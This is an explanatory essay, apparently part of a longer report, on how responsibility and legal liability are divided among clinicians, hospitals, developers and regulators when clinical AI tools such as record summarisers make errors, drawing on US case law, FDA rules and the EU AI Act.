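| Friction | Slow the system down | Adding a second signature for a dangerous drug |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeping a sign-off mainly to protect physicians' work |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Putting a patient's vague symptoms into medical terms |

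These roles require different things. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives honest reasons for the result must understand how the software reached it, but doesn't need to be able to change it. A person can be made a scapegoat just by being present, even if they can neither understand nor change the result.

A hospital pharmacist who reviews 200 AI-proposed doses in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. She may be very good at stopping a tenfold overdose, but she has not met the patients and can't tell them why the software proposed one drug rather than another. If the hospital also makes her answerable for every dose, it gives her a second role that she has neither the knowledge nor the time to perform. A family doctor, by contrast, can explain a decision to someone she has known for years but may never notice that the software has become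 less accurate.

Human review can still be worthwhile. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person reviewed them, and 44% when someone did. Review prevented many false accusations, but no reviewer could fairly have vouched for the accusations that remained.

They also call it "entirely predictable" that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", because doctors value their jobs. An interest in keeping jobs is a reason to ask which role a proposed sign-off serves, but it doesn't make the association's arguments wrong.

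Crootof and colleagues argue that adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses is a trap, which they name after the Fitts list's way of dividing tasks. They want regulators to state the person's role, consider the setting, and then regulate the person and machine as one system. American railway rules already do some of this. Designers of automatic train controls must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity to take in information, and give adequate warning before the operator has to act. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience.

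A hospital that followed the railway example would have to record, say, that it expects doctors to catch 60% of serious errors in AI summaries, and then measure whether they do. If they caught only 30%, it would have to change the screen, the workload or the software before it blamed a doctor. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it replaces a vague duty to check with a specific expectation that the hospital can test.

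It would also be expensive. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that their models come from fields where expert agencies regulate heavily because failures kill people. The users and settings of medical software also vary more than those of train cabs, so detailed rules about screens might not suit every clinic.

Price has since gone further, arguing that clinicians are often unavailable for oversight, ineffective at it, or both, according to Michigan Law. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that, for now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision. This would relieve clinicians of an impossible task, but patients would then need someone else to answer for the result.

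### A thyroid nodule and the single reviewer

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026) argues that this form of oversight moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

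The clinician would face much the same dilemma if a human colleague disagreed with her. But she could ask the colleague what he had seen, and he would share the blame if he was wrong.

The example also weakens the claim that a doctor's personal stake protects patients. Suppose 100 nodules look harmless to the doctor and suspicious to the AI, and five are cancers. A biopsy for everyone finds all five but puts 95 people through a needless procedure. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the cancers are and what the patients want. The doctor's own interests favour the biopsies, because few people will complain about one that brings good news, while a single missed cancer with an AI warning on file could damage her career. Blame therefore gives her a reason to choose what is easiest to defend, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspected that radiologists who accepted AI alerts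 were doing this.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a broader case in the *Lancet* in June. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who runs a global health information network, reproduces their summary. They call human oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection, for three reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale.
- A single reviewer, whom the model treats as neutral, may miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in more than one way, such as older women from an ethnic minority.
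- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly.

A single doctor, however careful, may see too few patients to notice that a tool works less well for one group. Suppose a tool misses a disease in 6% of older women from one minority and in 3% of other patients. A doctor who sees 30 of these women a year would expect about two misses instead of one, and could not tell the difference from bad luck even if she found out about both. A hospital group that sees 3,000 would expect 180 instead of 90, a difference it could notice.

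*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment. Its results suggest that physicians may find AI malfunctions difficult to detect, and making them assess the case independently did not improve their oversight. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may need to share accountability.

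Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat AI as one input to their deliberations, communities would govern the systems and could suspend harmful ones, and institutions would take over liability from individual clinicians. The first remedy does little for a doctor with no time to deliberate. Community governance could protect groups whose problems a hospital has overlooked, but suspending a tool that helps most patients would also do harm, and someone would have to weigh that harm against the protection. Moving liability to institutions is the best justified of the three, because they know the most about the system and have the most control over it.

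### Results that doctors already take on trust

Doctors have long acted on results they can't check. A doctor who adjusts a drug after a potassium test, for example, probably doesn't know how the analyser works. Lawton and colleagues make a similar comparison with software that interprets heart tracings. If the comparison is fair, it may seem inconsistent to excuse a doctor when an AI summary is wrong.

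But the doctor answers only for how she uses the potassium result, while the laboratory answers for producing it. If the laboratory swaps two samples and the result looks plausible, few people would blame her for acting on it. People would blame her, though, if she accepted an implausible result, such as a nearly fatal level in someone who feels well, without repeating the test.

This division is fair because laboratories test their analysers against samples with known values, reject unsuitable specimens, and have someone in charge of quality. A hospital could do much the same for AI summaries by measuring the error rate on its own patients, making each summary list the notes it drew on, and naming a person who answers for the tool. Without these safeguards, the doctor has to answer for how the summary was produced as well as how they use it.

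An AI summary differs from a lab test in how easily the doctor can notice that something is missing. When she orders a potassium test, she expects a result and notices if it doesn't arrive. If a summary omits a bleed, nothing in the summary alerts her to the omission.

### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone answerable

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands. Twenty-eight said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for outcomes, and 23 said developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 people must have said both.

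One doctor said they sign the treatment orders and asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice "falls on the developers". A junior doctor feared that patients would blame the clinician if the AI recommended an unnecessary invasive test. A developer wanted an agreed procedure for deciding whether a triage mistake was the user's error or the algorithm's. The study covered one trust, included no patients, and may have attracted staff with strong opinions. A white paper from Shared CAIRE, a British project on AI and clinicians, also describes frontline staff as wary of how AI will affect their decisions, licences and patients, and warns that they may ignore tools that overburden them.

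The research literature does little to settle the matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Accountability came up in 27 of them, and 13 held that the clinician remains responsible. Two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision, although the clinician remains formally responsible. Strong and colleagues call this a "responsibility-control mismatch". They found that studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested it, so there is almost no evidence on whether making clinicians responsible makes patients safer.

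Bagave and colleagues favour joint accountability, partly to avoid scapegoating. The danger is that each party blames another. In the case of the missing bleed, the developer could blame the hospital's settings, the hospital could say the doctor should have checked, and the doctor could say the screen showed no warning. The patient might then get no answer from any of them.

The danger is smaller once the duty to explain is separated from blame. One named doctor can owe the patient an explanation even if several parties were at fault. One party's fault also need not reduce another's. The hospital's failure to display the three-year limit doesn't excuse the doctor for asking only about recent bleeding. Somebody still has to pay compensation, and Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pool that risk through insurance.

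Sharing responsibility works best if each party has a defined part before anything goes wrong. The treating doctor could answer for the questions she asked and how she used the information. A named person at the hospital could answer for choosing, configuring and monitoring the tool, and the developer for disclosing its limits and correcting faults. This is clearer than making everyone answer for everything, because the patient and the regulator would know whom to ask about each failure. But the doctor could still explain only her own part unless she could find out what the software had done.

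### Records that let a reviewer retrace a decision

Hospitals already hold meetings where clinicians review a missed diagnosis and ask what was known at each step. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Decision2Care, meant to make an AI's work reviewable in the same way. A language model's written explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. Decision2Care instead assigns a probability at each step to every option on a list, such as possible diagnoses or tests, and produces no written reasoning. Fixed rules then turn the probabilities into actions, for instance by ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The system logs the question, the patient information it had at the time, the probabilities and the rule.

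One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

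A reviewer can also remove a piece of evidence and run the decision again. Bao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions, where its average accuracy was 86.5%. When they removed the results for two pancreatic enzymes, accuracy in the pancreatitis cases that had them fell by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source made no difference. In one full run the system made 71 wrong diagnoses and flagged 67 of them for a clinician because its confidence was low. The researchers traced each of the other four, where its confidence was high, to a single imaging report, and removing that report corrected the diagnosis in three of them.

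The study used past records, and no clinician relied on the system to treat anyone. It therefore shows that a reviewer can find out what the software relied on. It does not show that doctors would make better decisions or that investigators would assign blame more fairly. The method also depends on fixed lists of options, which a free-text summary does not have.

A record for a summary tool could be simpler. It would keep the software version, the notes the tool read, the exact summary the doctor saw and when she saw it, any source notes she opened, and what she prescribed. For the man with the old bleed, this record would distinguish between several explanations. The fault lies in the tool's limit or settings if it never read the old note, and in how it summarises if it read the note but left out the bleed. If the screen showed that the summary went back only three years, the doctor had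 a warning. The hospital could also add the missing note and run the tool again to see whether the bleed appeared.

Such a record can also be unfair to the doctor. If it shows that she approved a summary in eight seconds but not that she had 30 patients that day, it makes it easier to use her as a moral crumple zone. An administrator in the study by Nouis and colleagues described a more balanced approach, in which the team logs each AI recommendation and whether staff follow it, and investigates both the algorithm and the people using it when errors recur. Clinicians at the same trust were concerned that AI logs did not feed into its process for investigating serious incidents.

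## How law and professional rules assign liability

If the man with a past stomach bleed has another bleed while on his blood thinner and sues, the logs of what the summary tool read and which notes his doctor opened become evidence. In the United States, he could sue the doctor, the hospital and the tool's developer, and he would have to prove something different against each.

| Defendant | Legal ground | What he would have to prove |
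|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Negligence (malpractice) | A careful doctor would have found out about the old bleed, and he would then probably have avoided the new one |
| Hospital, for its staff | Liability for an employee's negligence | The same, and that the doctor was acting as the hospital's employee |
| Hospital, for itself | Negligence | It chose, set up or supervised the tool carelessly, and this led to the bleed |
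| Developer | Product liability or negligence | The tool had a specific defect or lacked a necessary warning, and this led to the bleed |

Courts have decided few liability cases involving medical AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering screen could influence a case about a language model.

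### The claim against the doctor

A doctor is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonably careful doctor in her field would. This benchmark is called the *standard of care*, and other doctors usually testify about what it requires. Mello and Guha explain that where software was involved, the patient has to show that it was unreasonable for the doctor to follow its output, or to depart from it. That is difficult if a tool works well for most patients and badly for a few, because the doctor may have had no way of knowing that it would work badly for this patient.

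The man with the bleed has a simpler argument, which hardly depends on the software. He can say that any careful doctor asks whether a patient has *ever* bled seriously before prescribing a blood thinner. His doctor can reply that she did ask about bleeding, and that the screen was headed "Medical history" and gave no sign that anything was missing. Blaming the tool may not help her much, because many courts have been unwilling to excuse malpractice on the grounds that a technician or a manufacturer made a mistake.

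The standard of care also changes with ordinary practice. If most family doctors come to rely on summaries without opening old notes, an expert could truthfully testify that a doctor who did the same acted as her colleagues do. But Mello and Guha suggest that courts may eventually regard a failure to adopt new tools as harmful in itself. If a chatbot can search the whole record for serious bleeding in 20 seconds, a doctor may find it hard to defend never having used it.

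He must then prove causation, and he can lose on this point even if she was careless. Suppose 6 in 100 men like him would have a serious bleed within a year on the treatment he received, but only 2 in 100 would on the treatment he would have received if the doctor had known his history. Four of every six bleeds were then avoidable, so his probably was, which meets the usual test of "more likely than not". If 4 in 100 would still have bled on the better treatment, only two of every six bleeds were avoidable and he would probably lose, although some courts compensate patients for a lost chance.

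### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many American doctors work as independent contractors, in which case the hospital may not be liable.

He could also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for instance because it knew the tool read only three years of notes and never told its doctors. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. Many states place special limits on malpractice suits, such as caps on damages. A hospital that calls its summary tool administrative, to stress that doctors make the decisions, might give up some of that protection.

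Mello and Guha advise hospitals to estimate the legal risk of each tool from four factors: how likely it is to make errors and of what kind, how likely someone is to catch them in time (the catch rate), how much harm the uncaught errors would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A hospital that measures the catch rate has good evidence that it took care, unless it finds that doctors miss most errors and then does nothing.

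The fourth factor matches patients' interests less closely because it depends partly on how easy negligence is to prove. A tool whose omissions nobody notices would count as a lower legal risk without being any safer.

### The claim against the developer

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, but American courts have hesitated to apply it to software, which is intangible. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design-defect claims partly because it did not consider algorithms to be products. Where a claim can go ahead, most states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. Plaintiffs have to explain how and why the software made an error, not just show that it did.

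For the omitted bleed, this depends on whether the tool read the old note, which can be checked only in the logs. If the tool never read the note because of its text limit, he can point to a specific design choice and a simple alternative, such as printing the dates the summary covers. If it read the note and left the bleed out, he may never find anyone who can explain why.

The closest precedent is *Lowe v. Cerner*. According to Mello and Guha, the court upheld a claim that drug-management software had a defective user interface, which led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. The software misled them about the state of the patient's care, much as a summary with a hidden gap would, even though it had recommended nothing.

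### A heart screening that came back normal

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia) shows what can happen when a doctor reviews a software report but not the material behind it. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a family-medicine clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had the inherited heart defect that had killed his father at 56.

The clinic ran heart tests under licence from a company called HeartWise. It sent the measurements to the company's office in Texas, where staff entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor there evaluated the data. The report marked the heart ultrasound as normal, and one of the clinic's two doctors reviewed the report's findings. He later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died. In September a nurse practitioner went through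 the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, essentially told him he was healthy. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found an inherited heart condition.

His widow sued the company, the clinic and its doctors, and lost against all of them in the trial court. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that result:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed |
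| Fraud by HeartWise, over its advertising | Revived, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on it |
| Fraud by the clinic, over material in its waiting room | Failed, because little suggested he would have acted differently without it |
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |

The last ruling was purely procedural. It leaves open whether a careful doctor would have looked at the film.

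Lawyers have taken most interest in the failed negligence claim against the company. The court rejected it for several reasons, and *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, stresses that the software licence left final responsibility for interpreting scans with the clinic. The firm suggests that developers can reduce their risk by making clear in marketing and training that AI supplements independent medical judgement rather than replacing it.

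That is sensible advice for developers, since the claim that survived against HeartWise concerned its marketing. The company told the court that its product was a screening program, not a diagnostic one, but had advertised in its brochure that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". But the advice also means that developers can use the principle that clinicians decide as a legal defence. This is how a clinician can become the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

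### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate those settlements based on what a jury would probably decide. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

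When AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had seen nothing, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also found nothing. The effect of the AI is the difference between these conditions, not the percentages themselves, because many jurors would favour a badly injured patient whatever the software had found. That difference should worry radiologists, because their mistake was the same in both conditions.

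Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. They were right to consider it, because a jury hears only about a flag that was real. If 60 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a good radiologist has to overrule most of them.

Bernstein fears more *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order scans and other tests mainly to protect themselves. His team found that double-checking the AI's results could make jurors more likely to think a doctor had met the duty of care. The extra check would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

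Research at Johns Hopkins suggests that jurors' suspicion of doctors goes beyond radiology. In the studies it discusses, people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, apparently because they see physicians as being in control. A jury might be more lenient with the doctor of the man with the bleed, since that doctor did not overrule anything. But jurors may treat a summary that leaves something out differently from a second reader who agrees with the doctor, and nobody appears to have tested this.

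### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions.

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
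4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The radiology triage software described earlier fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it. A program that reads clinical notes and blood results, suggests a blood thinner and cites the guideline could meet all four conditions. If it does, its developer can sell it without first showing the FDA that it works.

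The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption narrowly. To qualify, software generally had to offer the doctor a set of options, because the agency considered a single specific recommendation too much like an instruction. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad options just to make a list. But someone has to judge in advance that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single recommendation has less to prompt her to think of another.

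Under the fourth condition, the clinician's review is the reason for lighter regulation. According to The Regulatory Review, current guidance expects clinicians to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". But the software only has to be intended to make that review possible. Its developer does not have to show that doctors carry out the review, or that they catch errors when they do. If the experiments on automation bias are a fair guide, many doctors will skip the review or miss errors.

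The condition also does not cover omissions. A program could meet it by citing its guideline and listing the facts it used, even if it never opened the note that records the old bleed.

Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites Epic's sepsis model as an example of the inaccurate tools that lighter regulation can allow into use. Many hospitals used the model to warn of sepsis, but in an outside validation study it missed 67% of patients who had the condition. Because hospitals deployed it as decision support, only their own governance applied, and the FDA had not cleared it. A doctor reviewing the alerts could not have caught the missed cases, because the model produced no alerts for them.

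Developers whose software is not a device avoid FDA oversight, but they also lack a legal protection. Under a doctrine called *pre-emption*, patients cannot bring some injury claims in state courts over certain devices that the agency has already cleared. Lawsuits over other software could therefore, in principle, make up for some of the missing regulation, but only if patients can discover the defect and prove it.

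Price, the legal scholar who doubts that clinicians can oversee AI well, proposes that the FDA ask developers how their systems perform with minimal oversight, and that experts audit random samples once a product is in use. Regulators would then rely on measurements of the software instead of assumptions about doctors. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid post-market monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but that framework would not cover software outside the legal definition of a device.

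### When an insurer's software recommends a denial

American health insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment. Software can sort these requests and recommend which to refuse, but several states now require a person to make the refusal. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. KFF reports that eight states enacted laws in 2026 that limit insurers' use of AI alone to deny or reduce coverage.

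These laws apply to refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. This difference is sensible because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

The obvious way around such a law is to approve the software's denials in batches. The word "individually" rules out approving them all with a single click, but it does not guarantee that anybody reads them. Suppose the software recommends 600 denials a day and one medical director has eight hours to review them, or 48 seconds each. If the director clicks through them one at a time, the insurer can say that a physician reviewed each case, and on paper this will be true.

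A regulator could check for batch approval by asking how long each review took and how often the director disagreed with the software. If the director overturned only two of 10,000 recommendations, either the software is very accurate or the review is a formality. An independent physician could find out which by reviewing a random sample of the denials.

Unlike a doctor in a clinic, the medical director reviewing a claim works for the company that saves money on a refusal, has probably never met the patient and may hear nothing of the consequences. There is a strong case here for requiring a human decision and for checking that one is made. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA wants physician review of coverage decisions and regular audits of AI-driven review tools. It also cites a 2025 AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance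 on AI for coverage approvals.

Some states also regulate the use of AI in clinical care. KFF reports that a California law will require health facilities, from January 2027, to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. The law could help a doctor whose employer presses her to follow the software, but it does not give her the time she would need to question its output.

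### The European Union's rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26 sets duties for *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Cognizant adds that deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months and immediately report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities. Six months is short for medicine, because a patient could bleed a year after the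 prescription, when the hospital may already have deleted the record of what the summary tool read.

Both articles cover only high-risk systems. These include medical devices that need a safety assessment by an outside body, and uses listed in the Act itself, such as triaging emergency patients. An ambient scribe or summary tool that is not a medical device may fall outside both groups, even though it shapes decisions.

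The duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate.

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured patients to get compensation, which the AI Act does not itself provide. The directive treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Cognizant points out that companies that build AI into medical devices, apps or patient support programmes count as manufacturers under the directive.

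A European patient whose bleed was omitted in the same way would have to prove that he was injured, that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. If he had a plausible case, the court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. The court could also presume a defect or causal link if he showed it was likely and the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

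The directive also limits the defence that developers took from the Sampson case. A developer's contract with the hospital cannot remove its liability to the patient, and it does not owe the patient less because the doctor was also at fault. The developer could still argue that the tool was not defective, since its instructions told doctors to check the record. But in deciding how safe the tool had to be, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and doctors can be expected to read less of the record when a summary is sold as a way to save reading time.

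Claims against the doctor or the hospital for negligence remain a matter for each country's own law.

### What American doctors want changed

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability that the association will now ask state and federal lawmakers to enact. NewsBreak and Bettelheim describe its main requests:

- Physicians should not be liable for choosing not to use an AI tool or for declining its recommendation.
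- If a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable and not the physician who used it as intended.
- If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a particular product, it should be responsible for harmful errors that result.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

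The policy followed a liability framework that the AMA published in October. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and that it criticises *indemnification clauses*, the contract terms that settle which party pays for the other's losses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that patients are protected only if each of the three groups answers for its own part.

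The third request is the easiest to defend. When an employer makes a doctor use a summary tool, only the employer controls the choice. Disclosure would help both doctors and patients, because a doctor who knows that the tool reads only three years of notes can ask about the rest.

The mock jurors' judgments suggest that the request to protect doctors who decline AI advice responds to a real problem. But a doctor can also decline correct advice without good reason. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts judged the clinical officer's response unjustified for most of the serious alerts they reviewed. Complete protection would cover even a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without reading it. A narrower law would serve patients better. It could provide that disagreeing with AI is not in itself evidence of negligence, but still leave the doctor to show that her decision was reasonable.

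### The case for leaving liability with the clinician

Developers can fairly reply to the AMA that they do not examine the patient and cannot control whether a doctor reads the warnings, opens the sources or uses a tool on patients it was not designed for. If developers paid for every injury, doctors would have less reason to check the tool's output. Developers would also charge for the risk, and might withdraw tools that help most patients.

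This argument is strongest when the doctor chose the tool and could easily have found the error. It is weaker when the hospital chose the tool. Physicians evidently want more say in that choice, as AMA (2026) found that 85% want to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. The argument is weakest when the defect was hidden. The doctor with the misleading summary chose how to use it, but she could not have heeded a limit that nobody had told her about.

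Contracts with developers assign much of the liability before any patient is hurt. Mello and Guha suggested in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market and could demand good terms, such as developers paying for errors in the model's output while hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a practice with three doctors will probably have to accept the standard licence.

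The bargaining has become harder as AI does more by itself. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them. He says the provider is still liable in most states when something goes wrong. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Anderson sees a possible change in Utah, which is considering shared liability. Doctronic, the company testing AI prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance. An insurer that covers an AI system has to price the risk of the system's mistakes, which gives the insurer its own reason to ask for the error rates that hospitals and juries often lack.

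### What licensing boards expect

A medical board works separately from the courts. It can restrict or remove a doctor's licence for falling below professional standards and, unlike a plaintiff, it does not have to prove that the lapse injured anyone. The doctor who asked only about recent bleeding could therefore win the lawsuit on causation and still face a complaint.

State medical boards have so far placed more responsibility on doctors than the AMA would like. Law360 interprets the 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) as placing responsibility firmly on the doctor, even if a hospital or other employer supplied the AI. Patients therefore know whose conduct the board will examine, but this approach is hard on doctors who had no part in choosing or configuring the tool. Boards have little power over those who did, because they license people, not software.

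In early October 2026 the federation convened a workgroup to draft recommendations on how state boards should oversee clinical AI. On 12 November the federation and the AMA released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability, which set out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (cfelixcpa, 2026, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*). Neither the workgroup nor the proceedings bind a state board. Until a board adopts new rules, a doctor who signs off on AI-prepared information should expect the board to treat the decision as her own.
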